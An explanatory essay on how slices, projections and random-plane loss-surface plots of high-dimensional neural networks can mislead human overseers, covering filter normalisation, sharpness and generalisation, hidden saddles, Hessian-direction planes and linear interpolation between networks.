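# How low-dimensional views of high-dimensional models can mislead human overseers

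## Slices, projections and maps of a neural network

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixels of a photograph into a score for each of ten kinds of object. Its smallest part is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2025) define in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* as the function σ(w·x + b). A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the adjustable part of the network, and most people call all of them weights.

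Training means finding good values for the weights. A developer gathers examples x_i with the desired answers y_i and measures how far the network's answers are from them. The average error over all m examples is the loss,

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ),

where θ stands for the whole list of weights and ℓ for the error on one example. A training program changes all the weights by a small step that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a long list of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

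An overseer is anyone who must judge whether a model is safe or reliable, such as a researcher, auditor, regulator or manager. Overseers often rely on pictures of the model. In *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on why pictures that reduce many dimensions to a few can be unreliable. They note that people now use such pictures to explain large language models, and that conclusions which misrepresent the data can lead to flawed decisions.

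### Weights, inputs and activations

A list of n numbers is a point in a space with n axes, and a neural network has several such lists. One contains its adjustable numbers, or parameters, and weight space has one axis for each of them. ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015), has about 0.85 million parameters, and the copy used in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) has exactly 855,770. A trained network is a single point in weight space, and training is a path through it. The loss is a height above each point, which is why researchers speak of a loss surface.

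Input space has one axis for each number that goes into the network. ResNet-56 takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so its input space has 3,072 dimensions. Every possible image of that size is a point in this space, and nearly all of these images look like static. Activation space has one axis for each number the network computes between input and output, usually within one chosen layer. Each input produces one point in activation space, where researchers look for information the network has extracted from the input.

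The space a picture shows determines what it can be evidence for. Questions about retraining a model concern weight space, questions about altered images concern input space, and questions about whether a model internally separates true statements from false ones concern activation space.

### Three ways to flatten a space

A screen has two dimensions, and there are three common ways of getting down to them. The first is to cut. A slice consists of the values of a function on a line or plane through the space. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write it as

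f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη),

where θ* is the trained network, δ and η are two directions in weight space, and α and β are the coordinates on the screen. Each point of the resulting loss-surface plot belongs to an actual network with slightly different weights, and the height is that network's actual loss. A slice does not distort anything. It just leaves out everything that lies off the plane.

A linear projection maps high-dimensional points onto a plane. Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019) write it as Y = X·A in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, where each row of X is a data point and the two columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors. Every point appears in the picture, but points that differ only in directions perpendicular to the plane land on the same spot. The projection can shrink the distance between two points but never stretch it, so points far apart on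 the screen are at least that far apart in the full space. Points close together on the screen may still be far apart in the full space.

To make a neighbour embedding, a program, most often t-SNE or UMAP, moves points around the plane until, as far as possible, near neighbours in the full space are also near neighbours in the plane. The embedding does not generally keep straight lines straight, and it can stretch distances as well as shrink them.

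A solid clay ball and a hollow rubber ball of the same size show how projections and slices differ. Both cast a disc-shaped shadow. A scatterplot of the projection also shows how densely the points lie, but Laa and colleagues still find it difficult to tell a full sphere from a hollow one this way. In four dimensions, a hollow sphere projects to an evenly filled disc, with no sign of the hole. A slice through the centre distinguishes the two balls, because the clay gives a full disc and the rubber a ring. But the slice would miss a pebble in the clay slightly above the cut, whereas a projection with the pebble's points in another colour would show it as a dot.

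The neighbour embedding fails differently. To flatten the skin of the rubber ball, it must either cut the skin, as mapmakers do when they put Alaska and Siberia at opposite edges of a world map, or press together parts that were far apart.

According to *Prosection views* (Furnas and Buja, 1994), projections easily display structure of low dimension, and sections (the paper's word for slices) easily display structure of low codimension. An object's codimension is the number of dimensions it lacks compared with the space around it. In a room, a wire has dimension one and a wall has codimension one. The wire's shadow is a curve that resembles the wire, while the shadow of a bent wall is mostly a dark patch. A flat cut through the room meets the wall in a curve that traces its bend, but it meets the wire in only a point or two and almost always misses a grain of dust. For structure between these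 extremes, Furnas and Buja propose cutting first and then projecting, and they call the result a prosection.

In a space of 855,770 dimensions, a plane in general position will miss any object with a codimension above two, which includes objects with as many as 855,767 dimensions.

Two examples from Laa and colleagues show how much a projection can hide, even with only five dimensions. For a statisticians' competition in 1986, David Coleman of RCA Labs simulated pollen measurements and hid the word "EUREKA" in the middle of the data. In ordinary projections the surrounding points cover the word, but a very thin slice makes it visible. The second example is a wine classifier that uses five variables. The boundary between two of its classes looks almost straight in projection, but a slice shows that it bends near the centre.

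Slicing a set of data points soon becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows, because hardly any point lies exactly on a given plane and the slice needs some thickness. Laa and colleagues choose the thickness to keep the share of points in the slice roughly constant. For a ball of radius 1, the slice then includes points up to 0.1 from the plane in three dimensions, 0.46 in five and 0.98 in a hundred, which is almost at the surface of the ball. Functions are easier to slice, because a computer can evaluate them at any point on any plane. For this practical reason, people mostly draw slices of losses and model outputs, and projections or neighbour embeddings of activations.

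### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

A popular way to choose the plane is to pick two random directions, meaning directions drawn without regard to the function under study. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) warn in *Mathematics of Data Science* that intuition from two and three dimensions often misleads in high ones, and give the equator as an example. If we call any direction in a high-dimensional ball north, nearly all of the ball's volume lies very close to the equator, which is everything at right angles to north. Because this is true for any choice of north, each of the plane's two random directions is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand.

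A theorem that seems to go back to the mathematician Émile Borel, with a proof in *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010), tells how close to perpendicular. Let α be the angle between two random directions in n dimensions. As n grows, √n·(α − π/2) approaches a standard normal distribution. The angle therefore typically misses 90 degrees by about 1/√n radians. Near 90 degrees the cosine of an angle is practically equal to this miss (apart from the sign), and a standard normal variable has an average absolute value of √(2/π), so the expected absolute cosine is about

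√(2/(πn)).

Li and colleagues quote the same formula but omit the word "absolute". Without absolute values, the average cosine would be zero, because positive and negative cosines are equally likely. For the weights of ResNet-56, the formula gives an average absolute cosine of roughly 0.0009, which corresponds to an angle about a twentieth of a degree from a right angle.

A random plane in n-dimensional space captures, on average, 2/n of the squared length of a fixed direction. If the direction has length 1 and the plane's two axes are extended to a full set of n perpendicular axes, the direction's squared components along them add up to 1, by the Pythagorean theorem. Because the plane is random, the average squared component is the same for every axis, so it is 1/n for each and 2/n for the plane's two axes together.

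| Space | Dimensions n | Average absolute cosine of two random directions | Average share of a fixed direction's squared length in a random plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary space | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Inputs of ResNet-56 | 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.00065 |
| Weights of ResNet-56 | 855,770 | 0.0009 | 0.0000023 |
| Weights of DenseNet-121, a larger image classifier | 6,956,298 | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 |

Drawing more random planes hardly helps. The chance that a random plane holds more than a share x of the squared length is (1 − x)^((n−2)/2). For ResNet-56, the chance of exceeding a share of one ten-thousandth is about 3 in 10^19, so even a billion random planes would almost certainly all fall below that share. Random projections are far more useful when there are few variables. *Hole or grain?* (2020) describes the grand tour, an animation that runs through randomly selected projections while the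 viewer infers the whole shape from how they change. A patient viewer can learn much about five variables this way, but a ResNet has far too many weights for the method to work.

Böttcher and Wheeler explain that many people who plot loss surfaces choose their two axes at random because such axes are almost perpendicular without further work, which leaves the plot with no noticeable skew. For the same reason, the axes are also nearly perpendicular to any particular direction an overseer might care about, so the plot shows little of how the loss changes along that direction.

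The result has limits. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, treat it as folklore that needs exact conditions, and study separately the cases where the dimension stays fixed and where it grows with the number of directions. If the dimension stays fixed while the number of random directions keeps rising, some pair must eventually be close together. The theorem also doesn't apply to directions computed from the network itself, which can lie at any angle to each other.

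### Four equally distant points do not fit in a plane

A second problem with flat maps is that they cannot show more than three points at equal distances from one another. Two points fit on a line, and three equally distant points form a triangle in a plane, but a fourth has to rise out of the plane to form a tetrahedron. In general, n equally distant points need n − 1 dimensions. The most even flat arrangement of four points is a square, whose diagonals are 41 per cent longer than its sides, so a flat map has to show some pairs as closer than others. Ten groups of activations at equal distances from one another would need nine dimensions, and a flat map of them would show some groups as closer together than others, although no such difference exists.

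Distances between random points in high dimensions are usually nearly equal. The squared distance between two points x and y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. If all the points have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to each other, 2x·y is close to zero and every pair is about √2 apart. Jeon and colleagues make the general point that distortions are inevitable with any method, because low-dimensional spaces have fewer degrees of freedom.

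The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Bandeira and colleagues cover in part of a chapter, guarantees that a suitably scaled random projection nearly preserves all the distances within a set of points, provided it keeps enough dimensions. The number required grows with the logarithm of the number of points and with the inverse square of the acceptable error. For a thousand points and an error of 10 per cent, it is at least in the hundreds. Reducing a million dimensions to hundreds greatly reduces computation, but it is still far too many for a person to view on a flat screen.

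### Some directions and all directions

The plots described above show how a model behaves in the plotted directions, but an overseer usually needs to know more. The overseer may need to know how the model behaves in every direction, as when a developer claims that no small change to an image will alter the model's answer. Or the overseer may need to know about the directions that will matter, such as those in which customers will retrain the model or attackers will push its inputs. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations computed to cause an error, show that such directions can be quite unlike random ones.

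Slices support some claims better than others. If a slice contains a single point where the model fails, the claim that the model works in every direction is false, because that point is an actual network or an actual input. A slice without failures shows only that failure is not common in the directions drawn. This is sometimes enough, as when weights are rounded to save memory. Rounding disturbs the weights more or less haphazardly, so a few random slices are reasonable evidence about the harm. Li and colleagues, whose loss-surface plots are probably the best known, warn readers that they see the surface "under a dramatic dimensionality reduction" and should interpret the plots with care.

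Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a language model, and an auditor must decide whether users could easily retrain it to give dangerous instructions. The company submits a plot with the trained model in the middle, two random directions in weight space as axes, and the rate of dangerous answers as the height. The rate is close to zero across the whole plot, so the model appears to stay safe however its weights are changed, and the auditor may approve the release even if the model is easy to retrain. Retraining moves the weights in a direction computed to change the answers quickly. If the model has a billion weights, the plane shown in the plot contains on average only two billionths of that direction's squared length.

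## Random planes through the loss surface

The plot in the auditor's example follows a method by Li and colleagues, who wanted to know why training works well with some network designs and fails with others. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and plotted the loss in a random plane around each trained network. Some of the plots show a smooth bowl, while others show many jagged peaks and valleys.

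### Drawing the plot

The recipe starts from the trained weights θ*. A program draws two lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, each as long as the list of weights, to serve as raw directions. It then rescales both lists piece by piece, a step called filter normalisation. A filter is the group of weights that computes one output channel of a layer or, in a fully connected layer, the output of one neuron. Let d_f be the part of a random direction that belongs to filter f, and θ_f the trained weights of that filter. The program replaces d_f with

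(d_f / ‖d_f‖) · ‖θ_f‖,

where ‖·‖ stands for the length of a list of numbers. Each filter in the direction is now as long as the corresponding trained filter, so a step of 0.1 along the axis moves every filter by a tenth of its own length. Li and colleagues do not move the parameters of batch normalisation, an operation that rescales the outputs of a layer to unit variance.

For each pair of values of α and β on a grid, the program sets the network's weights to θ* + αδ + βη, where δ and η are the rescaled directions, and records the average loss on the training images. A 51 by 51 grid requires running 2,601 networks on 50,000 images each, or about 130 million predictions.

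The best-known result concerns skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. Li and colleagues trained ResNets, which have skip connections, and versions without them. Without skip connections, the plot for a 20-layer network showed a bowl with regular contours. At 56 layers it showed ridges, pits and large regions where the steepest way down does not lead towards the centre, and at 110 layers the loss rose steeply in all directions shown. They could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections. With skip connections, the bowl was almost as wide at 110 layers as at 20. Layers with more filters also gave wider bowls. Li and colleagues conclude that skip connections keep the loss surface from becoming chaotic, which helps explain why very deep networks need them.

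The jagged plots support this conclusion more strongly than the smooth ones, because a loss surface that looks like a bowl in one plane can have many other shapes outside it.

### Why the filters need rescaling

Without filter normalisation, two copies of the same network can produce very different plots. The classifiers above use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the fixed function in their neurons. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. If a developer multiplies all weights and biases in one layer by 10 and the weights in the next layer by 0.1, the changes cancel and the network gives the same output for every input.

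A network with two weights shows how rescaling weights can change the plot. Its output for input x is b·max(0, ax), and its only training example is x = 1 with the desired answer 1. For positive a, the squared error is (ab − 1)². The weights a = 1, b = 1 give zero loss, and so does the rescaled copy a = 10, b = 0.1, which defines the same function. Raising b by 0.1 changes the original network's output to 1.1 and its loss to 0.01, but changes the rescaled copy's output to 2 and its loss to 1. The rescaled copy looks far more sensitive only because adding 0.1 changes a weight of 1 by only 10% but doubles a weight of 0.1. Filter normalisation makes the steps proportional to the weights, so both copies give the same curve.

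This matters because researchers had treated the width of a minimum as a sign of how well a network would generalise, or perform on new examples. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it, and flat if the loss rises slowly. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect of batch size, the number of examples from which the training program computes each step. Networks trained with large batches generalised worse, with a drop of up to 5 per cent, and ended up in markedly sharper minima. As *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) summarises it, the proposed explanation was that steps from small batches are noisy, and the noise drives the weights out of sharp minima towards flatter ones. Flat minima can also be expected to generalise because the loss surface for new data differs a little from the one for the training data, and a small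 shift raises the loss only slightly where the surface is flat.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) replied with the rescaling argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by α and dividing the next by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. The rescaling divides the Hessian's block for the first of these layers by α² and multiplies the block for the next by α². A suitable α can therefore make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, unless the Hessian is zero there. Flatness can also be measured by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum, but each minimum belongs to an unbounded set of equivalent networks, and Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite, so all minima are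 equally flat by this measure. The argument rules out reading generalisation directly from the width of an ordinary loss plot, but leaves open whether a better definition of flatness predicts it.

Li and colleagues ran into the same problem with networks from ordinary training. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier, with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images, and plotted the loss without filter normalisation. The small-batch network appeared to lie in a wide valley and the large-batch network in a narrow one, as Keskar's group had found. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at every step, the large-batch network appeared to have the wider valley. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times. Small batches mean more steps in each pass through the data, so weight decay had shrunk the small-batch weights further,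 and smaller weights make a minimum look sharper. With filter normalisation most of the difference disappeared, but the large-batch minimum was still slightly sharper, in agreement with the network's higher test error.

The batch-size problem is at least partly avoidable. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) covers work that attributes the poorer generalisation to fewer weight updates and removes it by adjusting the number of updates. It also reports that training on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 images when larger batches used larger step sizes and training began with a small step size.

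### Flatness and performance on new data

Li and colleagues found that minima that were flatter in their filter-normalised plots consistently had lower test error. But they compared a modest number of networks by eye, and many of these also differed in depth, width or skip connections.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, made a much larger comparison and measured sharpness numerically instead of judging it by eye. Their measure, adaptive sharpness, is the rise in loss when each weight changes in proportion to its own size, so multiplying one layer's weights and dividing the next layer's by the same factor does not affect it. They concentrated on the worst-case version, which uses a search program to look for the change within a given limit that raises the loss most. They compared only networks of the same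 design.

Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. The team also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet. Most of these versions had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Across the 72, flatter versions tended to do worse on unusual pictures, such as sketches. For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45 to 95 per cent.

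These models are large, and the original claim came from small ones, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured the sharpness of those that got at most 1 per cent of their training images wrong. Sharper networks did worse only among those trained with the same alterations to the training images. Across all the measured ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another.

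Their explanation is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Large steps lead to flatter minima. Large steps help when a ResNet starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features the model already has, so flatness accompanies good results in the first case and bad results in the second. In a simple model that they could solve exactly, the right measure of sharpness depended on the data. Average sharpness suited a problem in which few inputs matter, while worst-case sharpness suited a problem in which many inputs matter.

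The idea has still had practical success. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights, is based on it, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits the method with consistent gains across many network designs and datasets. But this success does not prove that flatness is the cause. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks and found three kinds of case. In the first, flatness provably guarantees generalisation. In the second, the flattest networks generalise badly and the method fails. In the third, some of the flattest networks generalise badly but the method still works, so something other than flatness must be responsible.

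An overseer with filter-normalised plots of two copies of one model therefore has little reason to prefer the copy whose plot shows the wider bowl. This criticism is weaker against Li and colleagues' findings about skip connections, because those findings concern differences between designs, which Andriushchenko and colleagues deliberately left out.

### Positive and negative curvatures cancel

A bowl also seems to show that training ended at a minimum, where the loss rises in every direction. The alternative is a saddle, a point with zero gradient where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Böttcher and Wheeler worked out what a random plane through such a point looks like on average. (They call these slices random projections.)

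Near a point with zero gradient, a step of size t along a direction η changes the loss by about ½t²·ηᵀHη, where H is the Hessian. If we measure η along the Hessian's principal directions, whose curvatures are κ₁ to κₙ, then

ηᵀHη = κ₁η₁² + κ₂η₂² + … + κₙηₙ².

For a random direction with standard normal components, each squared component is 1 on average, so the expected curvature is κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κₙ, the trace of the Hessian (tr H). Both axes of the plane have this expected curvature, and the expected cross term between them is zero. The expected plot is therefore a round bowl if the trace is positive, a round dome if it is negative and flat if it is zero, but never a saddle. For example, a point with curvatures 3, −1 and −1 has a trace of 1, so the expected plot is a bowl even though the loss falls along two of the three principal directions.

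Filter normalisation changes the weighting in this sum, but positive and negative terms still cancel. It rescales each filter's part of the random direction to length ‖θ_f‖ and leaves its orientation random, so the expected curvature becomes the sum over all filters f of (‖θ_f‖²/n_f)·tr H_f, where n_f is the number of weights in filter f and H_f is that filter's block of the Hessian.

Li and colleagues had already written that the curvatures in a random plot are weighted averages of the full surface's curvatures. If the plot curves downwards somewhere, the full surface does too, but a bowl shows only that positive curvatures dominate. Böttcher and Wheeler object that the plotted curvatures average the Hessian's entries, not its principal curvatures. The objection is narrower than it sounds, because in the formula above the curvature along any direction is a sum of principal curvatures with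 non-negative weights. The two papers differ more in emphasis. Li and colleagues call their analysis reassuring, whereas Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using flatness in a random plot to measure generalisation, since large curvatures of opposite sign may have cancelled.

### How often a random plane shows the saddle

An average can hide a lot of variation, so it matters how often a single random plane reveals a saddle. Böttcher and Wheeler simulated this with a function whose curvatures they knew:

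L(θ) = ½θ₂ₙ₊₁ · (θ₁² + … + θ_ñ² − θ²_{ñ+1} − … − θ₂ₙ²).

At the point where the last coordinate is 1 and all others are 0, this function has ñ curvatures of +1, 2n − ñ curvatures of −1 and one curvature of zero. The point is a saddle whenever ñ is less than 2n.

A Gaussian approximation, which is not in the paper, gives a formula for the chance that a random plane shows the saddle. Write A = ηᵀHη and C = δᵀHδ for the curvatures along the two axes and B = ηᵀHδ for the cross term. The largest and smallest curvatures in the plane are m + r and m − r, with

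m = (A + C)/2 and r = √(((A − C)/2)² + B²).

They have opposite signs, and the plot shows a saddle, exactly when r is greater than |m|.

If many principal curvatures contribute and none dominates, A, B and C are approximately normal. Then m has mean tr H and variance tr H², the sum of the squared curvatures. The quantities (A − C)/2 and B have the same variance and mean zero, and all three are uncorrelated. The chance that r exceeds a given value x is then exp(−x²/(2 tr H²)). Putting |m| in place of x and averaging over the normal distribution of m gives

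P(saddle visible) ≈ (1/√2) · exp(−(tr H)² / (4 tr H²)).

| Curvatures of +1 | Curvatures of −1 | Trace | Planes that show the saddle, by the formula | Planes that show the saddle, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 71% | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.3% | about 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | practically none | none in 10,000 |

A balanced saddle is usually visible in a random plane, even though the expected plot is flat. When Böttcher and Wheeler averaged the entries of the plane's Hessian over many planes, the surface seemed flat. When they instead computed each plane's two curvatures and then averaged those, one average was positive and the other negative. A modest imbalance is enough to hide the saddle. For example, with 1,000 positive and 800 negative curvatures, the loss falls along 44 per cent of the principal directions, yet hardly one plane in two hundred shows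 a saddle.

For this case the formula predicts that about 27 of 10,000 planes will show a saddle, and the simulation found about 50. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but in both calculations more than 99 per cent of the planes do not show the saddle.

In their 2022 preprint, Böttcher and Wheeler state that 25 per cent of planes miss the balanced saddle, because they multiplied the probabilities for the plane's two curvatures as if these were independent. The curvatures are not independent, since the larger one cannot lie below the smaller. In the Gaussian approximation, multiplying gives exactly one quarter, while the correct calculation gives 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 per cent. The preprint also prints the Hessian with n negative curvatures, although the loss function implies 2n − ñ. For n = 500 and ñ = 800, the printed matrix would have a trace of 300, but the preprint gives 600.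 The December 2023 revision corrects the matrix and puts the share of planes that miss the saddle at about 30 per cent. The *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* has accepted the paper, as Böttcher and Wheeler's PhilArchive entry confirms.

The formula should not be applied directly to a trained network. It holds only when many curvatures are similar in size, and in a real network a few may be far larger than the rest.

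### Planes along the Hessian's extreme directions

Böttcher and Wheeler propose computing the principal directions with the most positive and most negative curvature and using them as the plane's axes. At a saddle, this plane always shows the loss rising along one axis and falling along the other.

The Hessian of ResNet-56 is an 855,770 by 855,770 matrix with about 730 billion entries, so writing it out is impractical. The method uses only products of the Hessian with a vector v. A program can compute such a product by taking the gradient of the loss, taking its dot product with v, and then taking the gradient of the result. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. A standard routine, the Lanczos method, repeats such products until it finds the eigenvalue λ with the largest absolute value. To find the eigenvalue at the other extreme, the program subtracts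 λ from all eigenvalues, which gives the one at the opposite end the largest absolute value. It then runs the routine again and adds λ back to the result.

Böttcher and Wheeler compared a plane of two random directions with the plane of the two extreme Hessian directions for each of five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues had trained three of the classifiers: ResNet-56 with and without skip connections, and DenseNet-121, in which skip connections link many layers.

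| Network | Most negative curvature | Most positive curvature | Training loss after training | Lowest training loss in the random plane | Lowest training loss in the Hessian plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | −16.4 | 5,007.9 | 0.000920 | 0.000910 | 0.000875 |
| DenseNet-121 | −109.1 | 1,937.5 | 0.000807 | 0.000803 | 0.0000614 |
| ResNet-56 without skip connections | −39,308.9 | 50,064,044 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
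| MobileNetV2 | −405.0 | 1,061,115 | 0.0493 | 0.0492 | 0.0490 |
| GoogLeNet | −8,208.8 | 1,427,483 | 0.0395 | 0.0391 | 0.0391 |

All five networks have directions of negative curvature, but the random planes for ResNet-56 and DenseNet-121 show the lowest loss almost exactly at the centre. Someone who saw only the random plot of DenseNet-121 would conclude that training had reached a minimum. But its Hessian plane contains a point with a training loss 13 times lower, 0.2 units from the centre along the direction of negative curvature.

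Hessian planes can mislead too. They show only the two most extreme of several hundred thousand or several million directions, so a saddle with a single falling direction can look like one with thousands. The curvatures also describe the loss only very close to the trained network. If the curvature of −109.1 continued unchanged, the loss of DenseNet-121 would drop below zero within about 0.004 units of the centre, which is impossible for this kind of loss. The curvature must therefore change long before the low point at 0.2. The eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the weights, as Dinh and colleagues showed. A developer could change every number in the two curvature columns by rescaling layers, so comparisons between rows in those columns mean little.

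Another proposal is to sample more than two directions. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* criticises the practice of sampling only one or two. It uses topology, the study of how the parts of a shape connect, to summarise a higher-dimensional region of the surface in one diagram.

### Whether the hidden saddles matter

Li and colleagues checked whether their plots hid negative curvature. At each point in several plots, they computed the most negative and most positive eigenvalues of the full Hessian and mapped the size of the first relative to the second. This ratio was small where the plot looked like a bowl and large where it looked chaotic. For DenseNet, the negative curvature stayed below 1 per cent of the positive over a large part of the plot. They concluded that the plots had missed no major feature.

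This defence is serious because it uses information from outside the plotted plane. It fits ResNet-56 well. By Böttcher and Wheeler's figures, the ratio there is 0.3 per cent, and following the negative direction lowers the training loss by only 5 per cent. It fits DenseNet-121 less well, since by their figures the ratio at the trained network is 5.6 per cent. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the ratio can be below 1 per cent over a large region and still be higher at the centre.

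The ratio is also an imperfect test of what a plot has missed. It compares the fall in one direction with the rise in another, but a network can move along the falling direction without climbing the rising one. How far the loss drops depends on the surface along the falling direction, and the only way to find out is to evaluate the loss there.

A better defence of the random plots is that the low point they missed was of no practical use. At that point, DenseNet-121's training loss is 13 times lower, but its test loss rises from 0.169 to 0.246 and its test accuracy falls from 95.63 to 95.32 per cent. The network already classified every training image correctly, so its training loss could fall only if it became more confident in those classifications. In the other four networks, the Hessian plane changed test accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who wanted a good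 image classifier and stopped training because of the random plots would have made the right decision.

Böttcher and Wheeler found a small benefit from using the Hessian plane in a different task. They trained a two-layer and a ten-layer network to reproduce a known mathematical function from 50 sample points. The training loss at the best point in the Hessian plane was lower than at the best point in the random plane, by more than 9 per cent for the two-layer network and more than 26 per cent for the ten-layer one. The test loss was also lower, by about 1 and 6 per cent respectively.

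The experiments were not designed to find dangerous models, and none of the hidden directions in them led to one. If height in the DenseNet-121 plot represented the rate of harmful answers, as in the auditor's example, an equally short step in a computed direction could matter much more.

### Estimating the mean curvature

Positive and negative curvatures cancel along random directions, which can hide saddles but makes these directions a good way to measure the trace of the Hessian. Dividing the trace by the number of weights gives the mean curvature, the average over all principal directions. Böttcher and Wheeler draw a random direction without filter normalisation, compute the loss at 50 evenly spaced points close to the centre and fit a parabola. The parabola's curvature estimates the trace, and averaging over many directions improves the estimate. In their two test cases, with true traces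 of 0 and 600, the estimates converged about as fast as those of Hutchinson's method, the standard technique, which needs products with the Hessian. Fitting a parabola needs only loss values, but the user has to choose a suitable interval, and the result may be less accurate.

The number of random directions needed to estimate the trace depends on the spread of the individual estimates, which have a standard deviation of √(2 tr H²), or about 45 in both test cases. When the trace is 600, an estimate from one random line is typically within about 7 per cent of the true value. When the trace is zero, the sign of an estimate from one line is unreliable, and Böttcher and Wheeler needed between 1,000 and 10,000 random planes to keep the errors below about 2 to 4.

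Adding small, independent noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight of a network at a minimum raises the loss by about ½ρ²·tr H on average. An engineer who wants to round the weights, or run the network on slightly unreliable hardware, can therefore estimate the increase in loss from a few random lines. Filter-normalised lines give the corresponding estimate for noise proportional to the size of each filter.

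## Straight lines between trained networks

A random plane passes through a single trained network. A straight line can instead join two networks, with weights θ₀ and θ₁. To draw it, a program mixes the two lists of weights in changing proportions and records the loss of each mixture,

L((1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁),

for values of t from 0 to 1. At t = 0.25, each weight is three quarters of its value in θ₀ plus one quarter of its value in θ₁. Researchers typically compute 50 or 100 mixtures. They draw the line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights to learn about training, and between two trained networks to learn whether both lie in the same valley.

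### From the starting weights to the trained ones

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, drew this line for seven models that did well on standard tasks, including classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and a language model. On most of the lines, the loss fell smoothly from start to finish. But the line for a convolutional network had a wide, low barrier near the start, and the line for a generative model of digits had a second dip with high error, which training had gone around.

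They concluded that "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize", but also wrote that training does not follow the line. They left open whether training never meets serious obstacles or only works well where there are none. In their appendix, a low but steep ridge kept one digit classifier in a narrow canyon during training, away from the line. Later readers mostly remembered the optimistic part. The survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) took these early plots as a sign that the loss surface is much nicer than people had thought.

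We can draw the line only after training has finished, because one end of it is the trained network. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a coarse search along the line could train the network well if we knew the correct direction. The plot doesn't show the hard part of training, which is finding that direction among millions of dimensions.

Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment with newer networks and found the bowl shape only on MNIST. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the test loss stayed near its starting value along most of the line. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the loss was measured at 100 points along the line and didn't drop until the very end. Frankle also drew lines to the final weights from points slightly later in training. From about step 16 of 62,560, the lines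 for the CIFAR-10 networks crossed a barrier of higher loss, which disappeared only after about 2,000 steps for ResNet-20 and 8,000 for VGG-16. Training still reached the final weights, so it must have gone around the barrier. One of Frankle's two explanations is that an untrained network performs so badly that the loss has little room to rise along a line from it.

The shape of the curve also depends on settings that have little to do with whether training succeeds. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) trained small classifiers on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures, and kept those with a training loss below 0.1. With ordinary gradient steps and learning rates up to 0.03, the loss did not rise along any of the 136 lines. When they used batch normalisation and Adam, a training method that adapts the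 step size for each weight, with learning rates of 0.03 or more, the loss rose somewhere along all 60 lines.

Lucas and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If a network's outputs moved in a straight line towards the correct answers as t increased, the squared error would fall the whole way. They prove that the error still falls the whole way if the outputs' direction of movement turns by less than 90 degrees in total. In practice, the settings that move the weights further also make the outputs turn more.

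In their most telling experiment, they drew lines to the same trained network from 15 unrelated random starting points. The curves along these lines had the same kind of shape as the curve from the network's real starting point. Since training never used the other 15 points, the curve's shape can hold little information about the route training took.

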